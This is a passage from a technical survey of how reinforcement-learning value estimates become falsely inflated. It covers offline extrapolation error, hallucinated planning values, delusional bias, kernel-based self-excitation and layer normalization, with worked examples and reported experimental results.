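| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
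| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |

Setting β = 0 removes the correction and leaves only a regularized critic. This setting performed best on HalfCheetah, LunarLander and Swimmer, but worse than the best pessimistic setting on the other six tasks. HalfCheetah also did not need the minimum in the TD3 experiments eight years earlier, while Hopper and Ant needed some correction in both studies. The best β ranged from 0 to 0.5 across tasks, and Özalp found no way to choose it except by trying several values on each task.

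On eight of the nine tasks, the penalty beat an otherwise similar method that takes the minimum of two critics. That comparison was uneven because Özalp picked β and the dropout settings separately for each task, and the other method had no dropout. The new method did less well against SAC and a version of SAC that predicts distributions of returns, two established methods that use the minimum. It had the best score on four tasks, and one of those two had the best score on the other five.

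Researchers also disagree about which uncertainty should make an agent pessimistic. Two critics' estimates differ most for actions with little data. Özalp argues that an agent should explore such actions, and that taking the lower estimate discourages this. The alternative is to penalize noise in the targets, but some of that noise comes from the task. In a navigation test, the best route on average led straight through an area with a small chance of a large penalty. As β increased, the agents became averse to risk and made wider detours around the area, although the goal was only to maximize the average return.

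Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use both corrections. They subtract a random multiple of σ from each critic's estimate and take the smaller result. They also give less weight to updates where σ is high. On six simulated robots, their method averaged 5,792, compared with 4,358 for TD3 and 4,127 for SAC. A moderate penalty improved results on Walker2d, but a large one made training unstable. Adding the penalty and weighting to DDPG, which has only one critic and so takes no minimum, clearly improved its results on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, so these measures can help without a second critic. It is unclear how much the minimum adds, because TD3 and DDPG also differ in other ways.

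In another experiment, Gao and colleagues added a false reward of about 1 to one step in 50, which at γ = 0.99 raises the value of a state by roughly 2. SAC's scores fell on HalfCheetah and Ant but rose on Hopper, possibly because the inflated estimates led it to explore more. Yet TD3 lost almost half its return on Hopper without the minimum of its two critics. The false reward was added regardless of the agent's action, whereas an uncorrected critic inflates the values of the actions that the actor then chooses.

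## Value taken from actions, states and plans that never occur (2018–2026)

A robot that learns in a simulator can try the actions its critic overrates, and the results pull the estimates down, even if new errors push them up again. But some targets contain an estimate that experience never corrects. In the earlier corridor example, the table entry for the jump started at 2 and stayed there because nobody in the records jumped. The entries for S2 and S1 therefore settled at 1.8 and 1.62, twice their true values. Since 2018, researchers have studied three forms of this problem, in which the target uses the estimated value of an action missing from the data, a state from which the agent never learns, or a plan that its network cannot carry out.

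### Actions missing from the data

In offline learning, the reward and next state in the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) come from fixed records, but the agent's policy chooses the action π(s′), which may not appear in those records. The critic outputs a value for that action anyway. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

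They proved that Q-learning with an exact table, trained on a fixed dataset, converges to the correct values of an altered task. In that task, each transition is as likely as it is in the data, and every missing action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry. In the corridor, the altered task gives a reward of 2 for the jump, so 1.8 and 1.62 are correct values there.

A neural network's extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but the positive ones are more likely to enter the targets, as with maximization bias.

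Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether ordinary off-policy learning could explain the failure. They trained two DDPG agents side by side on the simulated robot Hopper, using the same replay buffer, but only one agent controlled the robot. Both learned off-policy, because the buffer also held actions from older versions of that agent's policy. The agent in control learned well and its value estimates were stable. The other did much worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged.

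More varied or more expert data did not solve the problem. In a second test, the agent learned from a million steps of another agent's training, with a lot of random noise in the actions, and its estimates were still highly unstable. In a third, it learned from a million steps taken by a trained expert. It soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and its estimates diverged quickly.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the paired experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. An active agent played, and a passive agent with different starting weights trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order. The passive agents generally played much worse. In about 12 games, they also strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and these overestimates grew during training.

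The researchers then gave the passive agent the active agent's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping had therefore amplified the false values, but it was not the main cause of the poor play. After 100 million steps of ordinary paired training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Small errors in the values of rarely tried actions are enough to change which action ranks highest.

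The passive agent lacks corrective experience, because it cannot try an action it has misjudged and see the result. Consistent with this, passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, made no substantial difference. Ostrovski and colleagues had expected this because such randomness adds no new actions to the data.

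### Staying close to the data

One family of corrections keeps the policy near the recorded actions. When values are stored in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues take the maximum only over actions that the data contains for the next state. In the corridor example, this excludes the jump, so S3 is worth 1 and the values of S2 and S1 return to 0.9 and 0.81. If the task is deterministic and the data consists of complete episodes, the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data.

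Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so the version for neural networks, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), looks for similar actions:

1. A generative model trained on the data proposes several likely actions for the next state.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal within a small range.
3. Two critics value each action, and BCQ averages their estimates with more weight on the lower one.
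4. The target uses the highest of these averages.

BCQ imitates the data when it considers a single proposed action with no adjustment, and approaches Q-learning when it considers many proposals and can adjust them over a wide range. Its value estimates were stable in the robot tests, and it matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every one. It also clearly outperformed a noisy demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time.

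However, an agent restricted to recorded actions cannot discover a good action far from the data. If the jump really gave a reward of 2, the agent would never find out. Results also depend on the dataset. When a single policy had collected all the data, the methods tested in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) failed to outperform that policy.

Later work relaxes the restriction. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 method whose targets mix recorded actions with actions slightly outside the data. This limited extrapolation can help while still reducing overestimation.

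### Lowering the values of unseen actions

The other family changes the critic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared TD error. It lowers the values of actions that the policy prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. Let p(a) be how often the policy takes action a in a state, d(a) how often the data does, and κ the strength of the penalty. In an exact table, each update then aims for

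Q(s, a) = target − κ [ p(a)/d(a) − 1 ]

The penalty is zero if the policy matches the data, and 9κ if the policy always takes an action that appears in 10% of the records for that state.

The formula does not apply to an unrecorded action, because d(a) is zero and no target constrains the action's value. In the corridor, the penalty keeps lowering the jump's entry until the policy switches to moving down. The policy then matches the data, the penalty disappears, and S3 has its correct value of 1.

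Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough κ, the estimated average value of the policy's actions in each state is no higher than the true average. More data reduces the κ required. The guarantee does not cover every entry. If an action is common in the data but the policy never takes it, p(a) = 0 and its estimate ends up κ above its target.

This method, CQL, often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. On several datasets recorded from people, it was the only method to beat simple imitation.

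The penalty causes underestimation, which bootstrapping enlarges. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, and that action leads back to the same state, the error settles at 20 times the penalty when γ = 0.95. The action's value is then too low by 2.2κ if it makes up 90% of the data, and by 180κ if it makes up 10%, even if it is the best action available.

This may explain a result in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated robots. CQL performed worse as the share of random data rose. A larger share of random data makes the expert's actions rarer, so the penalty lowers their values more.

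Both families are still in use. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) keeps an existing method's critic unchanged and studies how the actor should improve on the data. *SMAC* (2026) notes that some methods restrict only the actions used in the target.

In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) similarly shift the policy's action a short distance before valuing it. The shift is in the direction that most increases the average of the two critics' estimates minus β times half the gap between them. They set β to 1 in every test, which makes this quantity equal to the smaller estimate. TD3 uses that minimum to value an action, whereas this method also uses it to choose one. Adding the shift to two existing methods improved their results on a standard set of offline tasks. The shift can move the action away from a false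 value only if the critics disagree about that value.

### States from which the agent never learns

Kumar and colleagues point out that offline Q-learning never has to value an unrecorded state, because every next state comes from the data. An agent that plans with a learned model loses this protection. Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990, updates its values with both real and model-predicted transitions. If the model predicts a state that cannot exist, the update target includes an arbitrary value for that state.

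Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call such values hallucinated. They hypothesize, as in a 2020 version of the work, that planning harms the policy when it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. To test this, they compared four kinds of planning, which differ in whether the model predicts what follows a state or what came before it, and in whether the target spans one step or several.

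| Direction and target | What a planning update does | Can a real state learn from a simulated one? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one step | Moves each state's value towards that of the next simulated state | Yes |
| Forward, several steps | Moves the real starting state's value towards that of a later simulated state | Yes |
| Backward, one step | Moves each simulated earlier state's value towards that of the state after it | Yes, if the path leaves the real states and returns |
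| Backward, several steps | Moves each simulated earlier state's value towards that of the real state where the path ends | No |

The last variant was new. They also tested a simpler version of backward planning that stops after one step, so its targets come only from real states too.

The main experiment used BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares with a reward of 1 at a goal in the center and a border that the agent cannot enter. The researchers deliberately gave each agent a model whose only flaw was that it predicted moves into the border. All table entries started at 1.

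Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent stands next to the border, 20 moves from the goal. From there, the goal is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Planning gives the move into the border a target of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the agent walks into the border instead. If the move leaves it where it is, the real update lowers the entry for that move slightly, but the next planning update raises it again because the border square still has a value of 1.

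The researchers ran each method 30 times for 250,000 steps. The three variants that can update the values of real states toward those of simulated states collected a little reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, they had high values all along the border, although the only reward was in the center. The two methods that updated values only toward those of real states collected far more reward and had no such unsupported values.

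Backing up only from real states works because real experience has updated the values in the targets. The model may still generate an earlier state that doesn't exist, and planning may give that state a wrong value, but no real state's target uses that value. In a neural network, updating the nonexistent state can still change the values of real states through shared weights. Aminmansour and colleagues expect this to do less damage, because the targets should agree better with what the network has already learned.

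BorderWorld was built to cause the failure, so the experiments also covered three standard tasks, using models learned from 100,000 transitions. Backward planning with several steps did best overall. The other three variants did worse than Q-learning without planning in Catcher and Puddleworld, but most variants beat it in Cartpole.

These results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because long backward paths also spread reward faster. The simpler version separates the two effects because it avoids hallucinated values but spreads reward slowly. It did well in Catcher and Cartpole but did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, so both effects seem to matter.

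The pattern was similar when the models kept learning during training, although continued learning helped forward planning more than backward planning. An agent that pursues a falsely high value collects data that can correct the model, but it stays away from falsely low values, so the model may never improve there.

A perfect model does not remove the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies offline agents that practice in a model. These agents start from recorded states and simulate only a few steps, to limit the build-up of prediction errors. Suppose every simulation starts in A, passes through B and C, and ends in D, which is a real state. The agent never tries an action in D, so nothing updates D's value, but the target for C still uses it.

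When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned models with the true dynamics, existing methods failed completely on most tasks. Those methods lower rewards where the model is uncertain, and a perfect model has no uncertainty. In one analysis, false rewards from the model would have had to be around 100 million to explain the exploding values. The actual rewards stayed below 10, so at γ = 0.99 no return could exceed 1,000, and almost all of the estimated value was phantom. In a simple test task, correcting only the values of these out-of-reach states restored learning. The method Sims and colleagues proposed lowers the value estimates instead of the rewards, and it still worked with a perfect model.

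### Plans that the network cannot express

A target can be unrealistic even if every state and action in it is real and well recorded. A network of limited size can represent only some policies, because changing its weights to favor one action in one state may change its choice in another. Q-learning still takes the best action in each next state separately. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) introduced the term delusional bias for the error that arises when a value combines choices that no single policy the network can represent would make together.

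Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. The agent starts in s₁. Action a₂ moves it to the next state or, in s₄, ends the episode with a reward of 2. Action a₁ ends the episode, except that in s₁ it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to s₄. All other rewards are zero. An unrestricted agent would always take a₂ and receive a reward of 2.

The approximator has only two weights, u and w:

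| State | Estimate for a₁ | Estimate for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | w | 0.8u |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.8u |
| s₃ | 0 | −u |
| s₄ | w | −u |

The agent takes a₂ in s₂ only if u is positive, and in s₃ only if u is negative. It can't do both, so the path worth 2 is impossible. The best it can do is take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₄, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights u = −2 and w = 0.5 produce this policy.

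Suppose the agent learns from one state at a time, starting with s₄, and fits each set of targets exactly. The results are as follows:

1. In s₄, the reward of 2 for a₂ sets u to −2, and w becomes 0.
2. In s₃, the target for a₂ is 2, which the estimate already matches.
3. In s₂, the target for a₂ is also 2, so 0.8u must equal 2 and u changes to 2.5. The estimate for a₂ in s₃ drops to −2.5.
4. In s₁, the target for a₂ is 2, which the estimate again matches. The target for a₁ is 0.3, so w becomes 0.3.

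The agent now expects 2 from a₂ in s₁. It moves to s₂ and then to s₃, where it prefers a₁, which ends the episode with no reward. The estimate of 2 matches Q∗, because an unrestricted agent could earn that much. But no policy this agent can represent earns any reward after taking a₂ in s₁, so for this agent the entire estimate is phantom value.

In ordinary online learning, the same conflict leads to a poor compromise instead. If the agent takes random actions half the time, the weights settle near u = −0.235 and w = 0.279. The agent then takes a₁ in both s₁ and s₄ and earns 0.3 instead of 0.5. Its estimate for the start is 0.279, which is less than it earns, so delusional bias can worsen a policy without creating phantom value.

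Lu and colleagues' remedy stores several values for each action, each with the set of weights for which it holds. The value of 2 for a₂ in s₂ depends on also taking a₂ in s₃. No weights allow both, because taking a₂ requires a positive u in s₂ and a negative u in s₃, so the method discards the value. Finally, it picks the weights with the highest remaining value in the start state, which gives the correct 0.5.

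They also tested small grids with random features, where the largest reward was 10. Standard methods produced policies that earned nothing in 9 of 10 trials on 4-by-4 grids and in all 10 trials on 5-by-5 grids. The remedy came close to the best possible return.

The drawback of this method is the number of value sets it must store and check. Checking whether a set of choices is possible is fast for a linear approximator but NP-hard for deep networks, meaning that no fast general method is known.

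*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the strict check with a penalty that applies whenever the network ranks another action above the one assumed in a target. With the same strength in every game, the penalty improved both DQN and Double DQN in 11 of 19 Atari games. With the best strength for each game, it improved DQN in 16 and Double DQN in 17.

Su and colleagues also built a full version that trains up to 16 sets of values with different assumed choices. It raised scores by 189% on average over 59 games when used to retrain only the last layer of already trained DQN networks. A few games account for much of this increase, including one in which the score rose 35-fold. Compared with 16 ordinary networks given the same extra training, it scored at least 10% higher in 16 games and more than 1% lower in eight. These gains suggest that delusional bias affects real networks, but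 the researchers did not measure the bias directly.

A related problem occurs without bootstrapping. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example in which an agent can go left through B and D for a total of 0, or right through C and E for a total of 2. The approximator gives B and E one shared value, and C and D another. While the agent goes right, it correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. B then also appears to be worth 3, so the agent switches to the left. There it corrects B's value to 0 and learns that D is worth −1. C now also appears to be worth −1 instead of 2, so the agent never goes back.

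### What could expose the false value

In all three cases, the trained agent can end up with no reward. The corridor agent estimates a return of 1.62, but it moves down twice, jumps and receives no reward. The BorderWorld agent walks into the border, and the agent with two weights estimates a return of 2 but stops in s₃. Comparing estimates with actual returns would reveal each error, but whether the agent can then correct it depends on the cause.

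| False value comes from | What it rests on | Would acting on it correct it? | Would a second estimator detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrecorded action | An initial value or a network's guess | Yes, but an offline agent cannot act | Only if the two estimates differ |
| A state without updates | An initial value or a network's guess | Only if the agent can reach the state or correct the model | Only if the two estimates differ |
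| An impossible plan | Real rewards that the agent cannot combine | Not reliably, because the choices still conflict | Usually not, if both networks have the same limits |

A double estimator relies on independent errors, which missing data does not guarantee. If both tables in the corridor initially value the jump at 2, the agent uses one table to choose the jump and the other to value it at 2. If the entries start at independent random numbers that average zero, the second table removes the bias on average, but each agent still has an arbitrary value that no reward will ever correct. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates helps more often, because networks tend to disagree where they have little data, but it can't correct a value that both overestimate.

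A second network can learn accurately from every recorded transition and still support the false value of an impossible plan. Lu and colleagues stress that this error differs from maximization bias, and the Atari results are consistent with that distinction. Su and colleagues' penalty improved both DQN and Double DQN, and in 15 of the 19 games, adding it to DQN helped more than switching to Double DQN.

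## Self-reinforcing targets in neural networks (2023–2026)

In an exact table, an untried action keeps its initial value, which limits the error it can pass back to other states. In a neural network, training on recorded actions also changes the values of unrecorded ones, and the estimates of offline agents often rise far beyond any possible reward. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), Yue, Lu and colleagues traced this growth to self-excitation, the feedback loop seen in the two-state task with values w and 2w. They also found a way to measure self-excitation in ordinary networks. In 2026, researchers described a related loop that starts with a real reward and counts it many times.

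### How one update moves another estimate

Let f(x) be the network's estimate for x, a pair of state and action. Its gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much the estimate changes per unit change in each weight. The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients of two pairs:

G(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The kernel is large if both estimates depend strongly on the same weights, and zero if they share none. A small update at x with step size α and TD error δ changes the estimate for x′ by αδG(x′, x).

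Now suppose the agent trains on a single transition that starts from x. Let x∗ be the next state together with the action that has the highest estimate there, so that δ = r + γf(x∗) − f(x). The update changes f(x) by αδG(x, x) and f(x∗) by αδG(x∗, x). The TD error therefore becomes

δ ← [ 1 + α( γG(x∗, x) − G(x, x) ) ] δ

If γG(x∗, x) is greater than G(x, x), the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, and the error grows. The reward doesn't appear in this condition, so the error can grow without any reward.

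In the two-state task, the gradients are 1 and 2, so G(x, x) = 1 and G(x∗, x) = 2. The condition becomes γ > 1/2, the threshold found earlier. In a table, G(x∗, x) is zero unless x∗ and x are the same pair, and the error shrinks in both cases.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, had already used the kernel to write the average update of all Q-values as

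Q ← Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

TQ holds the targets, D how often each pair occurs in the data, and K the kernel values between all pairs. These three factors correspond to bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which make up the deadly triad. Achiam and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees stability, but it is very strict. If all pairs are equally common and γ = 0.99, the absolute kernel values between each pair and all the others must sum to no more than 0.5% of that pair's kernel value with itself.

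They also described how generalization and missing data reinforce each other. A network that generalizes too strongly slightly raises the values of actions missing from the data, bootstrapping passes the increase to recorded states, and generalization then raises the missing actions' values again. Their algorithm, PreQN, cancels the generalization within each batch of data. It was stable on standard robot tasks without target networks, but it requires a lot of computation.

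### An eigenvalue that measures self-excitation

With many transitions, each update changes every TD error. Yue and colleagues collect the errors in a list u and show that, with very small steps, it changes by

u ← (I + αA)u, with A = γG(X∗, X) − G(X, X)

X is the set of all recorded pairs, and X∗ is the set of pairs whose values appear in the targets for X. G(X∗, X) is the matrix of kernel values between the two sets, and I is the identity matrix.

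Each eigenvalue λ of A corresponds to a pattern of errors that an update multiplies by 1 + αλ without changing its shape. If λ is positive, the pattern grows, and the pattern with the largest λ eventually dominates. (If λ is complex, the sign of its real part determines whether the pattern grows.) Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. When the agent updates both states of the two-state task equally often, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 6γ − 5, which is positive when γ exceeds the earlier threshold of 5/6.

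SEEM can be positive even if training on each transition alone would be stable. Suppose two recorded pairs lead to the same next pair, and each recorded pair has a kernel value of 1 with itself, −0.5 with the other recorded pair and 0.5 with the next pair. At γ = 0.9, training on one transition alone is stable because 0.9 × 0.5 is less than 1. If the agent trains on both and their TD errors are equal, the two updates partly cancel in the recorded pairs and add up in the next one. Each recorded estimate rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units, while the next pair's estimate rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit. The target therefore rises by 0.9 units, which widens the gap between it and the recorded estimates.

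### Testing the predictions

Yue and colleagues tested the theory on simulated robots and mazes from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They used TD3 but computed its targets with the current critic instead of a slowly updated copy. When they varied the discount factor, the value estimates eventually passed a million in the runs with a positive SEEM but not in the others. Within a run, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value.

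SEEM depends on the network's current weights, so it can warn of divergence early in training but not before training starts. The raw eigenvalue can also stay low while the value estimates rise. This happened in one maze run, where the eigenvalue showed an increase only after Yue and colleagues corrected for the overall size of the kernel.

The theory also predicts how fast the false value grows. With a linear approximator, the kernel is constant, so the false value grows exponentially. In a deeper network, the kernel grows with the weights, which speeds up the growth. When Yue and colleagues multiplied every weight of a three-layer network by 5, its output rose by a factor of about 125 and its kernel by about 625.

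For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, this means the relative growth rate of the error is proportional to the size of the error. The inverse of the error then falls linearly, and the error becomes infinite when the inverse reaches zero. To test this, Yue and colleagues built a task in which an agent moves around a plane in eight directions and never receives a reward, so every true value is zero. They trained a network with 200 hidden units on 100 random state-action pairs at γ = 0.99. A straight line fitted to the inverse error from steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network's output stopped being a valid number at that step. By the fitted line, the error was about 7 at step 500 and over 100 at step 600.

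Most programmers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by a similar amount at every step, however large the error is. For a diverging network with L layers trained with Adam, the theory predicts that the weights grow in proportion to the number of steps t, and the value estimates in proportion to t^L. The estimates of three-layer critics on the D4RL tasks grew with the cube of t, as predicted.

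### Why extreme actions gain the most

The actions that the diverging critics rated highest almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range, for example with a motor at full power. The recorded actions were much more moderate. A network with one hidden unit is enough to explain the difference. Let its output be a · max(0, wx) for a single input x, with w and x positive. Its kernel is

G(x, x′) = (a² + w²)xx′

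If the next input is twice as large as the recorded one, G(x∗, x) is twice G(x, x), as in the two-state task. At γ = 0.9, self-excitation occurs whenever the next input is more than 1.11 times as large. Larger networks built from such units also become linear far from their data, so their kernel grows in proportion to the distance. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, Yue and colleagues found that a small change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) caused a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). Extreme actions therefore gain the most from each update and keep the highest estimates, so the targets continue to come from them.

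Layer normalization stops distant inputs from producing ever larger outputs. Yue and colleagues proved that the kernel then has an upper limit at any distance. In the same test with normalization, the kernel was largest at the reference point and fell with distance.

For the last layer of weights, normalization has an effect like giving both states in the two-state task a feature of 1. The gradient for these weights is the vector of hidden outputs. If normalization gives all such vectors the same length, G(x∗, x) is at most G(x, x) and the TD error shrinks.

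This argument covers only one transition at a time. The earlier example of two transitions that are unstable together still holds when the lists have equal length, so normalization alone can't rule out divergence. The convergence proof by Gallici and colleagues has the same gap, which they close with ℓ2 regularization of the last layer. The gap seems small in practice. On Baird's counterexample, layer normalization accounted for most of the stabilizing effect, and ℓ2 regularization made little difference by itself. Layer normalization was enough on all their other tasks.

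Yue and colleagues also compared layer normalization with other techniques on one robot dataset. Dropout and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, did not prevent divergence. Batch normalization, which rescales outputs using averages over a batch of data, kept SEEM low at first, but SEEM later rose and the estimates oscillated. Normalizing the output layer's weights helped, but less than layer normalization did.

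### Learning from 1% of the data

Full recordings offer some protection against false values because the state that ends one transition usually starts another, so the value of its recorded action is updated too. To remove this protection, Yue and colleagues kept only random samples of individual transitions from nine robot datasets. With all the data, the best earlier methods averaged more than 90 points per dataset. With 1% of it, every method they tested averaged only about 6 to 17 points per dataset, and the values diverged for every method.

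These methods included CQL and TD3+BC, which trains TD3's actor both to imitate the recorded actions and to seek high values. Adding layer normalization to the critic raised TD3+BC's total from 70 to 228 points and CQL's from 50 to 300, which is still only 33 per dataset. With the full data, normalization changed the scores very little, as expected if its main effect is to prevent divergence.

Maze tasks show why staying close to the data isn't always a good substitute for layer normalization. The data contain many poor routes, so an agent has to depart from them to reach the goal. On one large maze, a method with a strong penalty for departing from the data never reached the goal. With a weak penalty, it did well at first, but then its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With the weak penalty and layer normalization, it remained stable. Over six mazes, normalization raised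 the method's average score from 29.6 to 73.1, and sampling successful routes more often raised it to 80.8.

### What normalization leaves uncorrected

*WOMBET* (2026) points out that normalization limits a critic's output to the size of its last-layer weights, even for unfamiliar inputs. The estimate can still be wrong, because training can enlarge those weights and the limit is unrelated to the rewards available in the task.

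Normalization may not correct the ranking of actions either. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest estimates were almost always at the limit, with or without layer normalization. The critic therefore still gave its highest estimates to actions for which it had no evidence.

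Layer normalization can also reduce performance. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) trained pairs of SAC agents on Walker2d, one with layer normalization in the critic and one without. Both made many updates per step of experience. An automatic warning for runaway values flagged 17 of the 32 runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. But in the pairs where it flagged neither agent, the normalized agent ended with about a third of the other's return. This shows that stable values don't guarantee good behavior, though the result comes from one robot and one training schedule, and Yue and colleagues saw no such loss.

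### The limits of the theory

The equation for u assumes that the highest-rated action in each next state stops changing. Yue and colleagues found that, after some training, this was true in every D4RL task they examined, and the kernel changed in size but hardly in shape. They suggest that extreme actions keep the highest ratings because they gain the most from each update, but say it is still unclear why training reaches this steady state.

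The analysis also leaves out the slowly updated target networks that most agents use. For a single transition, target networks only slow the growth, as in the two-state task. If the kernel is constant and the agent trains f(x) until it equals a frozen target before copying its weights, each copy multiplies the TD error by γG(x∗, x)/G(x, x), so the condition for growth is the same as before. With many transitions, freezing the target can change the outcome, as fitting each set of targets exactly does in Baird's counterexample.

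Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) concluded in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that target networks can compensate for updates that change some combinations of weights much faster than others. They proved that training converges, even with nonlinear networks and off-policy data, if the copying schedule is well chosen and some regularity conditions hold. Yue and colleagues found in tests on reduced datasets that a slowly updated target network and a second critic each improved DDPG's scores, and that layer normalization added a large further gain.

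The theory also covers only fixed datasets, because new experience changes both the data and the shape of the kernel. Layer normalization may still work when an agent collects its own data. SAC without a slowly updated target network scored almost nothing on Hopper and Walker2d, but adding layer normalization made it perform as well as ordinary SAC.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) removed some of these restrictions for infinitely wide networks in tasks without randomness. It derived an exact formula for the estimates when the data batches change and the agent temporarily freezes its targets, and tested the formula on a grid where the agent must find a key and open a door. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then fell back almost to zero. As on the combination locks,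 a low loss doesn't mean that the estimates are correct. The kernel of an infinitely wide network never changes, so the formula leaves out the accelerating growth that Yue and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

### One payment valued as an endless stream

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a loop that needs a reward to start it. They call it a self-reinforcing trap. It arises in networks for games such as Atari, where shared layers turn the screen into a list of features and a separate output for each action turns those features into a value. Two successive screens look almost the same, so they have similar features. The trap then works as follows:

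1. The agent takes action a in state s and receives a reward, which raises Q(s, a).
2. Because the next state s′ looks like s, the update also raises Q(s′, a), while the values of other actions in s′ change much less.
3. The maximum over actions in s′ therefore selects a again.
4. The new target, r + γQ(s′, a), is higher than the last one, so Q(s, a) rises further.

If Q(s′, a) rises to match Q(s, a) after every update, the estimate approaches the solution of Q = r + γQ, which is r/(1 − γ). For r = 1 and γ = 0.99, successive targets are 1, 1.99 and 2.97, and the limit is 100. That would be the correct value of an action that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the game gives that reward only once, the true value is 1 and the other 99 are phantom value.

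The kernel connects this trap to self-excitation. When Q(s, a) changes, a share c = G(x∗, x)/G(x, x) of that change carries over to Q(s′, a). If all values start at zero and the agent trains only on this transition, Q(s, a) settles at r/(1 − γc).

| Share that carries over, c | Estimated value of a single reward of 1 at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 |
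| Above 1.01 | Grows without limit |

Self-excitation begins only in the last row, where the target rises by more than the estimate. In the trap that Chen and colleagues describe, each increase in the estimate raises the target by a slightly smaller amount, so the false value has a limit. Layer normalization would not be enough to prevent this trap, because it helps keep c from exceeding 1, but the trap is already severe when c is just below 1.

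The calculation also assumes that nothing corrects Q(s′, a). Suppose the data includes a second transition, in which taking a in s′ ends the episode without reward. With c = 1, both pairs share one value, and the two targets are 1 + 0.99Q and 0. If the agent samples them equally often, the shared value settles at 0.99 instead of 100. But if the second transition leads to another similar screen, its target is 0.99Q, and the value settles at 50. Follow-up data therefore corrects the value only weakly as long as the screens keep looking alike.

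### The evidence from one game

To look for the trap, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions. In each batch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the highest-rated action in the next state was the action the agent had just taken. If the two were unrelated and all actions were equally common, about 1.8 transitions per batch (32/18) would match. Chen and colleagues report that the count was consistently high during training and take this as evidence for the trap.

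A high count is consistent with the trap, but other causes would produce one too. Alien takes place in a maze, and an agent moving along a corridor should usually keep going in the same direction. Exploration fell to 1% of moves early in training, so the agent had rated almost all recorded actions highest a moment before, on a nearly identical screen. The chance level is also too low if the agent favors a few actions. With only two actions, chosen independently and equally often, 16 of the 32 transitions would match.

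The count also included transitions without a reward, which the trap should not affect. A more direct test would compare transitions with and without a reward in the same run. If the trap occurs, matches should be more common after a reward, and the value of the repeated action should exceed the return the agent then collects.

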